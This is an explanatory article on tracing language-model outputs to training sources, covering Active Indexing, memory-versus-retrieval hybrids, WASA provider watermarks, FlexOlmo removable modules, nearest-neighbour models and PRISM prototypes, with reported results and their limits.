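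Citation precision on RepliQA kept rising as Huang and colleagues added generated text, up to about 16 times the size of the original corpus, the most they tried. Repeating the original documents with appended titles brought no such gain. Paraphrasing the documents and appending titles to the paraphrases helped, but much less for the same number of tokens. Practice at using titles in answers therefore explains more of the improvement than varied wording does.

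### Guessing from titles, and the two RepliQA scores

Titles, like the surnames in BioCite's identifiers, might let a model guess the source. Huang and colleagues tested this on RepliQA by ranking 6,822 titles by how close each was in meaning to a question and its answer. The right title came first in fewer than 10% of cases, and its average rank was 208th. The model's citation precision was 55.9% when the right title was among the closest matches, and 40.0% when the title gave the least help, with an average rank of 761st. The model evidently used hints from titles when it could, but it had also learned links it could not have guessed from them.

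Guessing works much better on Wikipedia, where an article's title is usually the name of its subject. In another preliminary experiment, a one-billion-parameter Llama model with only instruction tuning answered 34.7% of trivia questions correctly, but 59.6% of its citations were correct. It could often identify the right article without being able to answer the question. This probably explains why Qwen-2.5-7B scored 20.0% on ASQA without any indexing.

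Overall precision in the title-guessing test was 46.7%, almost twice the 24.4% that the same base model scored on RepliQA in the main experiment. The score was higher because the model had trained only on RepliQA's documents. In the main experiment, those documents made up only about 2% of a corpus of 390 million tokens, and the model also had to choose among the titles of Wikipedia articles, web pages and scientific papers. It once answered a question about Copenhagen's basketball season correctly but cited Wikipedia's article on Copenhagen instead of the RepliQA document about sports in the city that contained the fact. The model trained only on RepliQA couldn't make that mistake because it had learned only RepliQA's titles.

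The RepliQA-only model may have had other advantages. Its instruction tuning used only RepliQA questions, and it trained on about 16 times as much generated text as original text, compared with seven times in the main experiment. The gap between these ratios may overstate the second advantage. The generator wrote questions about up to ten entities per document regardless of length, so RepliQA's short documents probably had a ratio above seven in the main experiment. Huang and colleagues did not test these differences separately. Still, precision roughly halved when the corpus became 44 times larger, which is a bad sign for pretraining corpora that are thousands of times larger again.

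### Memory, retrieval and hybrids

Citing from memory is most useful when retrieval is unavailable or returns poor documents. Huang and colleagues compared citing from memory with retrieval at different levels of retrieval quality. They defined quality as the fraction of the five retrieved documents that came from a dense retriever, which compares texts by meaning. The rest came from BM25, a standard keyword search that worked much worse on these questions. At quality 0.2, for example, one-fifth of the documents came from the dense retriever.

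They also built two hybrids. The joint hybrid reads the retrieved documents, judges whether they are sufficient, and answers from the documents, its memory or both. The fallback hybrid first tries to answer from the documents alone and passes the question to the joint hybrid if it judges them insufficient. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on RepliQA.

| System | Retrieval quality 0.2 | Retrieval quality 1 |
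|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 31.9 | 31.9 |
| Retrieval only | 19.8 | 62.2 |
| Joint hybrid | 36.1 | 59.2 |
| Fallback hybrid | 32.9 | 62.5 |
| Better of memory and retrieval, picked with hindsight | 41.8 | 70.5 |

Looking documents up gave almost twice as many correct answers as memory when retrieval was good, but fewer when it was poor. Huang and colleagues found the same general pattern in their combined measure of citation precision and recall. However, keyword search did unusually badly here, and a well-built search system should give results closer to those in the right-hand column.

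The hybrids avoided the worst results but often failed to use what the model had memorized. With good retrieval, memory alone got 8.3% of questions right that retrieval alone got wrong. The fallback hybrid answered only 6% of those correctly, so it behaved almost exactly like plain retrieval. With poor retrieval, such questions made up 22% of the total, and the joint hybrid answered 58.2% of them correctly. It missed the other 42%, which the model had answered correctly without documents. A better way of deciding when to rely on memory could raise accuracy by several points without further indexing.

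### The cost of indexing a corpus

Active Indexing requires a lot of one-time computation. The generators added 2.75 billion tokens to a corpus of 390 million, about seven times its original size. Three passes through the combined text took 320 hours of computing time on H200 processors for Qwen-2.5-7B, compared with 43 hours for appended titles. Retrieval takes less computation at the start but more for each question, because the model has to read the documents as well as the question. Huang and colleagues report that retrieval uses about 130 times more input tokens per query.

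By a rough calculation, the training would take less computation overall than retrieval only after about ten million questions. Training on a token takes about three times as much computation as reading one in a prompt, so training on roughly nine billion tokens takes as much as reading 27 billion. If a question is 20 tokens long, retrieval adds about 2,600 tokens to the prompt, which comes to 27 billion after about ten million questions. This estimate leaves out the computation needed to generate the training questions and to run a search engine. A popular chatbot would reach ten million questions quickly, but a specialist tool might have to replace its documents first. Where good retrieval is available, using the training instead would make either one less accurate.

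The computation required grows with the corpus. At the same rate, indexing one trillion tokens would take about seven trillion generated tokens and more than 800,000 processor hours for a model with only seven billion weights. It is also unclear whether a model could retain so many links. *Search From the Start* (2026) cites evidence that models can store only a limited amount of factual knowledge, and instead teaches a model to write search queries from the beginning of pretraining. The best balance between memorization and retrieval probably varies between systems. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) divided a corpus between pretraining and a searchable store in different proportions, and found that the value of retrieval depended on the model's size, how much text it had trained on, the task, and whether it had already seen the stored documents.

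Indexing can also damage what a model already knows. After training on RepliQA alone, Qwen's perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 6.7 to 26.5 with Active Indexing, 32.2 with documents without titles, and 54.3 with appended titles. Much of the harm therefore came from the narrow corpus, and the generated questions seem to have reduced it. Huang and colleagues suggest that the higher perplexity reflects a change in style more than a loss of knowledge, because the trained versions differed little in accuracy on trivia questions. But all of the trained versions were about five to seven percentage points less accurate than the original model.

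### Source labels that speed up pretraining

Labelling pretraining text with web addresses can greatly reduce the amount of text a model needs. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, each document began with its web domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, for the first 90% of training. The last 10% used unlabelled text so the model would also work without labels. A model with 1.6 billion weights performed as well on average as one trained without labels on 50% more text. The labels also gave users some control over the output. Starting a prompt with Wikipedia's address made toxic output less likely, and starting it with the address of an invented quiz site improved answers to common-knowledge questions.

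The training algorithm did not count errors in predicting the address, because counting them slightly worsened the results. Training therefore did not push the model to learn which address belonged to which text.

Later findings differ on which labels help. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that web addresses sped up pretraining and that the other labels it tried did not. In *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) found that detailed labels of document quality helped too. Putting labels at the end of a document and training the model to predict them, as citation requires, also helped. Labels added for citation might therefore offset part of their overhead by making pretraining more efficient. Training would still need something like generated questions, because appended titles alone did little for citation.

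### Updating and deleting documents

A retrieval system can add or remove a document by changing its index. With Active Indexing, adding a document requires generating questions and training the model further, which risks more forgetting. *Inject, Align, Recover* (2026), which also tries to have a model answer questions about a fixed set of documents without retrieval, describes both recalling and updating facts in a model's weights as unreliable.

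Deleting a document is even harder, because taking "White House" off the list of permitted titles would stop the model from citing the page but leave the facts in its weights. If asked who designed the building, the model could still answer "James Hoban", but it would have to cite another page. That citation would be worse than none, because it would hide the use of a document that somebody had asked to remove. Huang and colleagues raise a related concern that a model better at naming its sources may also reveal more private or proprietary text.

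Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DebugLM*, offer a partial remedy that works on whole datasets. They gave each of five training datasets its own tag and trained models to refuse questions related to a dataset when its tag appeared at the start of the prompt. The models refused nearly all questions from the dataset whose tag was used and almost none from the others. A developer could block a dataset this way as soon as a problem was found, without retraining. However, the knowledge would still be in the weights, and controlling tens of thousands of separate documents would be much harder than controlling five datasets.

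Another option is to keep new documents in a separate part of the model. *RING* (Xu, Pang and colleagues, 2026) copies some of a model's weights and trains the copy to memorise new text, while the originals stay fixed to limit forgetting. When a question needs the new material, the model writes a short passage from memory, including the document's title, and answers from it. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outputs, gives higher rewards when the title and passage match the real ones more closely. The scoring uses literal matching because looser scoring might teach the model to write similar but incorrect passages. On about 170,000 news documents from after the base model's training, the system was as accurate as strong retrieval systems and ran 3 to 19 times faster.

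That is a much better result for memory than Huang and colleagues obtained, although they used different documents and retrieval systems. The design also lets developers add documents in stages. But the passage is the model's recollection of a document, so a reader still has to find the original to verify it.

Zhao et al. (2026), in *Pre-Training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, keep facts out of the weights. During pretraining, their method excludes factual values retrieved from an external database from the training loss, so the model learns to look them up and is under little pressure to memorise them. The model therefore does not cite from memory, but an editor can correct or delete a database entry without retraining it.

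## Tracing text to a data provider

If a newspaper wants payment when a model draws on its archive, identifying the newspaper may be enough, without identifying the article. Telling a few dozen data providers apart is much easier than citing one of thousands of titles. WASA, a watermarking method, trains a model to add a hidden code that identifies the provider to the text it generates. FlexOlmo instead gives each owner's data its own part of the model, which a developer can later remove.

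### A hidden code for each provider

*WASA* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives each data provider a watermark of ten characters that most software does not display. Each character is one of six, which allows $6^{10}$, or about 60 million, different watermarks. If we label the six characters a to f, an astronomy publisher's watermark might be "cafbbdeacf". The publisher's training text would then contain sentences like "The Moon is **cafbbdeacf** 3,475 kilometres across", but a person would see only the ordinary words.

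The company that trains the model inserts the watermarks. It marks only the 20% of each provider's sentences that score highest on a standard measure of distinctive vocabulary, because a sentence without distinctive words would teach the model little about which provider it came from. The company places each watermark at a random point in the sentence, so the model learns to predict it from both short and long stretches of text.

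Training starts from an existing model. For a sentence with words $u_1, \dots, u_k$ and a watermark $w_1, \dots, w_{10}$ after word $t$, it maximises

$$\sum_{j=2}^{k} \log P_u(u_j \mid \text{all earlier text}) \; + \; \sum_{j=1}^{10} \log P_w(w_j \mid u_1, \dots, u_t, w_1, \dots, w_{j-1}).$$

The first sum trains the model to predict the next word as usual, and the second trains it to predict the watermark from the words before it. $P_u$ is a distribution over the ordinary vocabulary, while $P_w$ is a distribution over only the six watermark characters. A special marker comes before each watermark, and when the model generates that marker, it switches from $P_u$ to $P_w$ for the next ten characters.

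An earlier version of the paper, *Source Attribution for Large Language Model-Generated Data* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2023), reports a test of this separation on a GPT-2 model with ten providers. The model identified the right provider 74.8% of the time when it predicted words and watermark characters separately, but only 44.0% when it had to choose among both together.

To find the provider, the company extracts the hidden characters from the output and looks for an exact match in its list of watermarks. The watermarks did little harm to the text, raising perplexity only from 12.5 to 12.7, though GPT-4's rating of the text's naturalness fell from 7.7 to 6.9.

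### Accuracy with more providers

Lu and colleagues' main test used scientific papers and treated each field of research as a provider. They gave the model the opening of a sentence from a provider's training text, without its watermark, and had it continue. An attribution counted as correct if the watermark in the model's continuation belonged to the provider of the opening. The table shows the percentage of correct attributions for Llama 2, a model with seven billion weights, and for a keyword search that looked for the provider whose papers best matched the output.

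| Providers | Keyword search | WASA | Right provider in WASA's top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60.1 | 77.4 | 99.4 |
| 25 | 46.1 | 72.4 | 96.6 |
| 50 | 26.9 | 63.2 | 90.5 |
| 100 | 19.9 | 49.9 | 82.3 |

With 500 Reddit communities as the providers, accuracy was 35.7%. It also fell quickly when providers supplied little text. GPT-2's accuracy on books dropped from 77.9% with ten to 18.5% with 100. Distinctive writing was easier to trace. Llama 2 was right 98% of the time for *Hamlet* but only 65% for *The Pickwick Papers*, perhaps because the ten books included another novel by Dickens.

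Attribution errors tend to credit the wrong provider. In the GPT-2 test with ten fields, about a quarter of the watermarks were wrong, and all of the wrong ones belonged to another real provider. Wang and colleagues also trained a model on watermarked text from five providers and unmarked text from five others. The model added a watermark to 12% of the sentences it generated from the unmarked text, crediting a provider that had not supplied that text. Most of a commercial model's training data would presumably be unmarked, so even a low error rate could produce many false attributions.

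Lu and colleagues define the source of an output as the provider whose data "correlates the most" with it, and they assume that this is whoever supplied the opening. To check that assumption, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 sort 500 outputs into the ten fields, and its answers matched theirs 89.6% of the time. But GPT-4 was judging what each output was about and had no information about how the training data had influenced the model. The accuracy figures therefore measure how well the model identifies whose text an output resembles, and even a correct watermark doesn't establish that the provider is a contributing or supporting source.

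### Editing the text

Anyone can delete the hidden characters with a simple program. The company can then run the cleaned text through the model again to generate a new watermark. With GPT-2 and ten providers, the new watermark identified the correct provider 71.6% of the time, compared with 74.8% for the original.

Changing the words caused a surprisingly small further drop in accuracy. When Lu and colleagues also inserted random words equal to a fifth of the text's length, accuracy fell to 65.1%. It was 70.0% when they deleted a fifth of the words and 69.2% when they replaced a fifth with synonyms. When Wang and colleagues had another model paraphrase the whole text, accuracy fell to 66.3%.

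This robustness comes from the model's ability to recognise a provider's kind of writing, and the model would also regenerate the watermark for a paragraph that a person wrote. Wang and colleagues in fact suggest that providers submit their own text to find out whether a company trained on it. A regenerated watermark therefore does not prove that the model wrote the text.

DebugLM, which can refuse questions related to a chosen dataset, also attributes its answers by recognition. When a developer puts a trigger at the start of a prompt, the model ends its answer with a tag naming a training dataset. Mo and colleagues report that the tag was right about 96% of the time with five datasets. A small separate classifier, trained to predict the dataset from the finished answer, was right about 98% of the time.

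The built-in tag did better than outside methods when answers were a single letter, which gave those methods almost no text to analyze. The model still had the question in its input, which may have been enough to identify the dataset. DebugLM also beat the other methods when Mo and colleagues gave each of 199 fictional authors a tag, but they consider it an open question whether tags could work for millions of overlapping sources. They also warn that someone could train a model to give false tags, which would make invented claims appear to come from a respectable source.

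### A separate module for each owner

*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) gives each data provider a separate part of the model. A language model is a stack of layers, each with a feedforward network that processes one token at a time. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has several of these networks, called experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each token. Developers normally train the experts and the router together on pooled data. FlexOlmo lets each provider train its own experts, so the data never has to leave the provider's computers.

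Shi and colleagues first trained a public model with seven billion weights on a trillion tokens of web text. Each data owner then copies the model's feedforward networks. The owner keeps the original networks and the attention mechanism fixed, and trains only the copies and a vector that the router uses to recognise text like the owner's. The vector starts as an average of numerical representations of 1,000 of the owner's documents.

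Each owner trains a module alongside the same fixed public model, so the developer can combine the modules without further training. In a trial with three datasets besides the public one, the combined model averaged 46.7 across 24 tasks, compared with 38.8 when the modules had not been trained alongside the public model and 36.9 for the public model alone.

In the combined model, a layer turns a token's representation $x$ into

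$$y = \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{top } 4} p_i \, M_i(x),$$

where $M_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$ and $p_i$ is its routing weight. The weight is larger when $x$ is a closer match for the expert's vector.

The full version combined the public model with seven modules, for news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, mathematics and Reddit. It averaged 52.4 across 31 tasks, ten points above the public model. Keeping the data apart lowers performance modestly. In the trial with three extra datasets, a final adjustment to the router raised the average to 47.8. An ordinary mixture-of-experts model trained on all the data together scored 51.5 with about twice the computation and 46.3 with equal computation.

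These datasets only stand in for real owners, and each covers a whole subject or type of writing. Two newspapers that report the same events would probably have similar router vectors, which Shi and colleagues found make modules harder to combine. Size is also an obstacle, because the seven modules took the model from seven billion weights to 37 billion. At about 4.3 billion per owner, 100 owners would add roughly 430 billion. WASA needs only another ten-character code for each new provider.

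### Removing a module

When Shi and colleagues removed the news module, the model got worse at writing news and stayed about as good at unrelated tasks. The possible loss was limited because the public model, whose training text excluded news articles, already scored 76.0 for news writing, compared with 80.7 for the full model.

Deleting a module and its router vector removes all the parameters trained directly on the owner's data. An optional step can still leave a trace of that data, because it adjusts the whole router using public documents chosen for their resemblance to each owner's data. Deletion also doesn't remove what the public model learned from copies of the data elsewhere, such as a newspaper's article reprinted on other websites, which may have taught it the same facts.

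Knowledge that starts out in shared weights is harder to remove. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes an attempt to move a Qwen3.5 model's hazardous biological knowledge into removable experts. After the first stage, deleting those experts lowered the score on a test of that knowledge only from 81.8% to 62.9%. After a later stage, deleting them lowered it from 80.8% to 32.4%, and a general knowledge score fell by about three points. These experts hold knowledge about a topic, which may come from many owners' data, so deleting them would not be a way to meet one owner's request to remove their data.

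### Why routing weights are poor evidence

Routing weights are not a record of whose data the model used. The router responds to how well a token's representation matches an owner's kind of text, and a sentence can sound like a newspaper even if no newspaper has printed the fact. If the news module had the highest weight while the model wrote that the Moon is 3,475 kilometres across, that would not show that the figure came from the newspaper's data. The router also has to choose four experts for every token, even when none of the owners' data is relevant.

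A module also contains information that didn't come from its owner's data. Each module starts as a copy of the public model's networks, so the news module could have inherited the Moon's diameter from public web text. Each layer also adds together the outputs of four experts, and the combination varies from layer to layer, so the expert with the highest weight may not be the one that determined the answer.

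*How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (2026) tested this in a model with 128 experts, eight of them active for each token. Removing groups of experts showed that the amount of text routed to a group predicted neither how much the model depended on it nor whether it served one particular ability. The model could do without a group that handled a large share of the text. Only the group for Arabic was a genuine module. That model's experts were not divided by owner, so FlexOlmo's may be more distinct, but the result is a good reason not to pay owners by routing weights alone.

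A better test is to remove the module and ask the question again, which takes no retraining. If the Moon's diameter disappears from the answer, the module probably contributed to it. If the answer stays the same, the module may still have contributed, because another module could also supply the figure. Neither result shows that the owner's documents support the figure.

### Credit, licences and withdrawal

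Data providers need different levels of precision from attribution, depending on what they want from it. Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models*, point out that a blanket licence can pay creators without tracing individual outputs. A writer who wants to build a reputation as an expert, however, needs readers to see which contributions are theirs.

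WASA is better suited to that kind of credit because it can attach a provider's name to a particular passage. The provider could be one person with enough published text. In a test with ten film reviewers, Wang and colleagues' model identified the right one 67.2% of the time. At that rate, about a third of the credit would go to the wrong person, so it would be a weak basis for royalties on individual passages.

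FlexOlmo is more useful for licensing. A developer can limit a module to customers whose licence covers its data, or leave it out of a commercial product if the data's owner allows only research use. The owner has to share trained weights, however, and these can leak some text. Given the first 32 tokens of each of 10,000 mathematics documents, FlexOlmo reproduced the continuation almost exactly for 0.7% of them, compared with 0.1% for a public model not trained on them. Shi and colleagues recommend that owners of sensitive data use training methods that formally limit such leaks.

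FlexOlmo also handles withdrawal much better. Deleting a provider's watermark from WASA's list, like deleting a title in Active Indexing, would remove the credit but not what the model learned from the data. An owner who never agreed to take part instead has to prove that a company used the data at all. *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge* (Cui, Wei and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by planting invented facts in the owner's text. *Watershed*, a recent benchmark, covers these audits, attribution among several owners, and tests of whether a model has forgotten withdrawn data.

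These methods do little to help a reader check a fact. Each field in Wang and colleagues' full collection contained nearly 3,000 papers, and a watermark for astrophysics doesn't narrow them down. The watermark may even make a false statement more convincing. One sample output from the study, correctly categorized as astrophysics, describes radio emission from galaxies but gives its strength at X-ray energies. That makes no physical sense, and no paper would support it.

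Checking the claim requires a particular document, which document identifiers try to provide. *DataDignity* (2026) instead searches for the document after the model has answered. It trained models on invented encyclopedia articles, then tested how well various methods found the article behind each answer. According to the paper, simple text matching can look effective just because the question, answer and article share rare names. A reliable provider label would at least reduce the number of documents to search.

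## Architectures that link predictions to training examples

Nearest-neighbour language models, which *Generalization through Memorization* (2019) introduced, read part of each prediction directly from stored text. The method takes a finished network and runs it over a collection of text. For every position it stores a vector that represents the context, along with the word that came next. When the model later has to continue a context $x$, it finds the $k$ stored contexts with the closest vectors and turns the words that followed them into a probability distribution, with closer matches counting for more. It then mixes this distribution with the network's own:

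$$p(y \mid x) = \lambda \, p_{\text{kNN}}(y \mid x) + (1 - \lambda) \, p_{\text{LM}}(y \mid x).$$

Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.25, and the stored text gives "3,475" a probability of 0.8 while the network gives it 0.2. The mixture gives it $0.25 \times 0.8 + 0.75 \times 0.2 = 0.35$. A reader can inspect the passages that supplied 0.20 of that, but the other 0.15 comes from the network's weights and has no visible source. *Long-Tail Crisis in Nearest Neighbor Language Models* (2025) points out that mixing makes a word more likely only if the stored text gives it a higher probability than the network does. NEST, a later method (2024), can copy whole phrases from stored text into its answer, so it can cite the passage each phrase came from.

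These models must store and search the text for as long as they are in use. Guide Labs, a company that builds language models people can inspect, has worked on two alternatives. PRISM condenses the training text into a set of vectors inside the network and links each vector to examples. Steerling-8B divides its predictions among labelled concepts and uses a separate search to find similar training text.

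### What a prototype represents

*Prototype Language Models* (Ley, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes PRISM as a change to the last step of an ordinary language model. Its central component is a bank of prototypes, which are learned vectors that each lie close to the vectors of many similar contexts in the training text. The idea comes from image classifiers that explain a label by showing training images that look like the new one.

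The largest PRISM model has 16,384 prototypes. The table shows four of them, with names that another language model wrote for them afterwards.

| Prototype | A training context that activates it | Next words it favours most |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological concepts | "which cultivates in each student a sense of" | purpose, belonging, ownership |
| Instruction verbs | "For more information, please" | visit, contact, see |
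| Year numbers | "which lasted until America entered World War II in" | 1945, 1941, 1944 |
| Place-name completion | "The Riverwalk in San" | Francisco, Diego, Antonio |

The last two rows show that a single prototype may hold too little information to identify the right answer. America entered the war in 1941, and the River Walk is in San Antonio, but neither answer is its prototype's top prediction. The prototypes represent kinds of continuation, such as a wartime year or a Californian or Texan city, so something else in the network has to select the right one.

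### From prototypes to a prediction

An ordinary model turns a context into a vector $z$, then multiplies it by a matrix $W$ to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. Higher scores become higher probabilities. PRISM compares $z$ with every prototype $p_i$ using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. It sets negative similarities to zero and keeps only the highest few, 32 in the largest model. These similarities, $a_i$, become the weights in a sum that approximates $z$:

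$$\hat{z} = \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{top } k} a_i \, p_i, \qquad r = z - \hat{z}.$$

The residual $r$ is whatever the prototypes fail to reproduce. The scores then split into one part per prototype and one for the residual:

$$\ell = Wz = \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{top } k} a_i \, (W p_i) \; + \; W r.$$

Each $W p_i$ is a fixed list of scores, so a prototype always favours the same next words, and only its weight depends on the context.

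Ley and colleagues give an example from a small model trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. In the prompt, a broken thing "can be fixed with a little". One prototype mainly raised the score of "bit", as in the phrase "a little bit". Another, for practical actions, raised "help", "work" and "fix". A third raised "love", "care" and "effort", and a fourth, for social support, raised "help", "love" and "patience". The score for "help" therefore came mostly from the practical and social prototypes. Twelve other prototypes and the residual also contributed.

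Because $\hat{z}$ and $r$ always add up to $z$, this step divides up the finished model's scores without changing its output. One could split any model's scores this way with arbitrary vectors, so whether the split means anything depends on how training shaped the prototypes and the network around them.

### Tying prototypes to training text

Training minimises a sum of four terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \lambda_{\text{REC}} \mathcal{L}_{\text{REC}} + \lambda_{R_1} \mathcal{L}_{R_1} + \lambda_{R_2} \mathcal{L}_{R_2}.$$

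$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual loss for predicting the next token. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{REC}}$ is the average squared length of the residual, so reducing it makes the prototypes account for more of $z$. The other two terms tie the prototypes to real contexts. For a batch of $T$ token positions and $K$ prototypes,

$$\mathcal{L}_{R_1} = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} \min_{t} \, (-a_{t,i}), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{R_2} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \min_{i} \, (-a_{t,i}).$$

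$\mathcal{L}_{R_1}$ pulls each prototype towards the most similar context in the batch. $\mathcal{L}_{R_2}$ pulls each context towards its most similar prototype.

On TinyStories, these two clustering terms raised the average similarity between a prototype and its nearest real context from 0.179 to 0.987, while increasing the prediction loss only from 1.244 to 1.251. For a sentence about a birthday cake, the leading prototype favoured "tiger", "gorilla" and "child" without the terms, and "cake", "pastry" and "cakes" with them.

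PRISM works much less well when added to an existing model. When Ley and colleagues attached prototypes to a finished TinyStories model and trained them, the highest average similarity was 0.473. A developer who wants well-grounded prototypes therefore has to plan for them before pretraining.

PRISM's prototypes each stand for a group of contexts rather than a single document, because a context can have many reasonable continuations and a training example shows only one. Some earlier image classifiers instead replace each prototype with its nearest training example at the end of training.

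### A trace from one forward pass

Ley and Adebayo (2025), in *PRISM*, an earlier announcement of the method, explain how the model gets from prototypes to training examples. After training, a program goes through the training text once and records the positions that activate each prototype most strongly. The similarity of the recorded examples levels off after about 1% of the text. If $S_i$ is the list for prototype $i$, and $\mu_{S_i}$ spreads a weight of 1 over that list, usually evenly, then the trace for the token at position $t$ is

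$$\mathcal{A}_t = \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{top } k} a_{t,i} \, \mu_{S_i}.$$

Suppose two prototypes are active, with weights of 0.6 and 0.3, and each has a list of ten examples. Every example on the first list gets a weight of 0.06, and every example on the second gets 0.03. The model computes the prototype weights when it predicts the token, and the lists already exist, so the trace takes no extra search.

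This speed depends on reusing each prototype's list of training examples for every prompt. Two prompts that activate the same prototype are therefore linked to the same examples, even if they concern different facts. For example, a sentence about the Moon's diameter might activate a prototype for numbers before a unit of length, and that prototype's examples could come from pages about bridges.

The lists are also tiny samples. Training on 10 billion tokens with 16,384 prototypes gives about 600,000 training positions per prototype, and each position can activate several prototypes. The listed examples are the ones most similar to the prototype, but they may have shaped it no more than thousands of others that the list leaves out.

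Another weakness is that the weights in the trace measure how closely a prototype matches the context, not how much it contributed to the chosen word. In the TinyStories example, the prototype for "a little bit" is active whichever word the model picks, so its training examples appear in the trace for "love" too. Multiplying each weight by the prototype's score for the chosen word would correct this, and PRISM already computes that number.

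Many prototypes also have little to do with facts. Ley and Adebayo estimate that about 35% specialise in word forms and another 20% in grammatical structure, while only about 7% cover medical and biological language. A trace can therefore accurately describe the model's computation and still mostly retrieve sentences with similar grammar.

### Tests of whether the traced examples matter

The direct test would be to retrain the model without the traced examples. Ley and colleagues have not done this and call retraining studies "an important next step". They expect a complication because retraining would also change the network's earlier layers, which determine which prototypes become active.

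Their closest test compares estimates of influence. For a training position $s$ and a prediction $q$, they calculate

$$S(s \to q) = \big\langle \nabla_{P} L_q, \; H^{-1} \nabla_{P} L_s \big\rangle.$$

The gradient $\nabla_{P} L_s$ describes how the loss on the training example changes as the prototypes move, and $\nabla_{P} L_q$ does the same for the prediction. $H$ describes the curvature of the loss, which is how quickly those gradients change. A high score means that moving the prototypes to fit the training example should also make the prediction more likely.

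Calculating this over a whole network is slow, and errors in approximating $H$ can be large. PRISM reduces both problems. Each training position affects only the prototypes it activated, so a program can store a short record for it in advance. The clustering terms also make the prototypes less entangled, which stabilizes the calculation with $H$.

Ley and colleagues tried this on a TinyStories model with 124 million weights, using five prompts. A simplified version of the score kept about 80% of the training sequences that the full version ranked in the top 5%. It was 470 times faster than EK-FAC, a standard way to estimate influence across a finished network, and the two methods' rankings overlapped substantially. But EK-FAC is also an estimate, and Ley and colleagues do not treat it as ground truth. The experiment also provides little evidence about the simpler trace, which uses neither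 gradients nor the word the model chose.

The other tests intervene on prototypes without changing the training data. On TinyStories, removing the prototypes' contribution raised the prediction loss by 8.08, while removing the residual raised it by 0.64. The prototypes clearly carry most of the information needed for the prediction, but this doesn't show which training examples that information came from.

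In another test, Ley and colleagues kept the 1.6-billion-parameter model fixed and trained a small controller to adjust how much each prototype contributed to each answer option. Average accuracy on four multiple-choice tests rose from 40.6% to 43.3%. The same kind of controller raised accuracy by only 0.3 points when used with a sparse autoencoder, which extracts features from an already trained model. Neither controller helped consistently on tests with two answer options, such as yes-or-no questions.

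When asked what an incandescent bulb produces more of than an LED, the model initially chose "white light". The controller weakened a prototype for colour and strengthened others for electricity and heat, which changed the answer to "heat". The training passages linked to those prototypes explain that a filament turns electricity into heat, so they are supporting sources for the corrected answer. But the test cannot show whether they are contributing sources, because the researchers retrieved them after the controller had changed the answer, and the controller had learned its adjustments from questions with known answers.

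In the last test, Ley and colleagues tried to stop the model from generating sexual content. They used a keyword filter to find 86 prototypes that favoured sexual vocabulary and suppressed them in 50,000 generations. To do this, they subtracted five times each prototype's contribution, which turns support for a word into a strong penalty against it. On a scale from 0 to 2, another language model's average rating for sexual content fell from 0.67 to 0.15, while its rating for text quality barely changed. Ley and colleagues describe this as effectively removing the impact of subsets of the training data, but subtracting each contribution once would have been closer to removal. Even then, the rest of the network would still have learned from the same data.

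### What PRISM costs

Ley and colleagues trained PRISM models with about 130 million to 1.6 billion weights, and ordinary models with the same underlying network. The table compares them after 10 billion tokens of training on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, or Nemotron-CC, a broader web collection to which the researchers added code and scientific text. Accuracy is the average over seven benchmarks, in per cent.

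| Training text | Approximate size | Perplexity, ordinary | Perplexity, PRISM | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 124 million | 21.45 | 23.56 | 44.23 | 42.91 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 350 million | 17.83 | 20.22 | 46.20 | 44.88 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 760 million | 16.18 | 18.38 | 47.35 | 45.22 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.6 billion | 15.24 | 15.96 | 48.89 | 48.95 |
| Nemotron-CC | 1.6 billion | 15.50 | 17.90 | 49.67 | 47.32 |

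Ley and Adebayo had earlier reported that PRISM stayed "within 5%" of ordinary models in both benchmark accuracy and prediction loss. That is a relative difference, which makes the gap in loss look small. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so in their 1.6-billion-weight model, a loss about 4% higher meant a perplexity about 12% higher.

The 1.6-billion-weight model in the table comes from a later, stronger run, and it matched the ordinary model's accuracy on FineWeb-Edu. On Nemotron-CC, PRISM was 2.35 points behind. It caught up only after training on 50 billion tokens, five times as many as the ordinary model was trained on. The extra training would presumably have improved the ordinary model too.

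The computing overhead is small by comparison. At the largest size, the prototypes add 26 million weights (1.7%) and reduce training speed by 2.7%.

### Steerling-8B's concept layer

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a larger model that also divides its scores into parts. It has eight billion weights and was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. It is a diffusion language model that gradually fills in a block of 64 masked positions, in any order.

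The parts in Steerling-8B are labeled concepts, and Guide Labs had to create the labels before training. A language model wrote about 500 million short tags for 44 million passages. The company grouped the tags into 33,732 labels, nearly all of them topics. It then trained a smaller model to label all 11 billion passages in the pretraining corpus.

A concept layer sits between the main network and the output scores. It splits the network's vector into known concepts, which have labels, unknown concepts, which the model discovers during training, and a residual $\varepsilon$. The score for an output token $y$ is

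$$\ell_y = \sum_{i} k_i \, K_i^{\top} W_y \; + \; \sum_{j} u_j \, U_j^{\top} W_y \; + \; \varepsilon^{\top} W_y.$$

Here $k_i$ is the activation of known concept $i$, a number between 0 and 1, and $K_i$ is the concept's learned vector. The product $K_i^{\top} W_y$ is how much the concept would add to the token's score at full activation. The terms $u_j$ and $U_j$ are the corresponding activation and vector for each of about 100,000 unknown concepts. In the finished model, at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts contribute to any one score.

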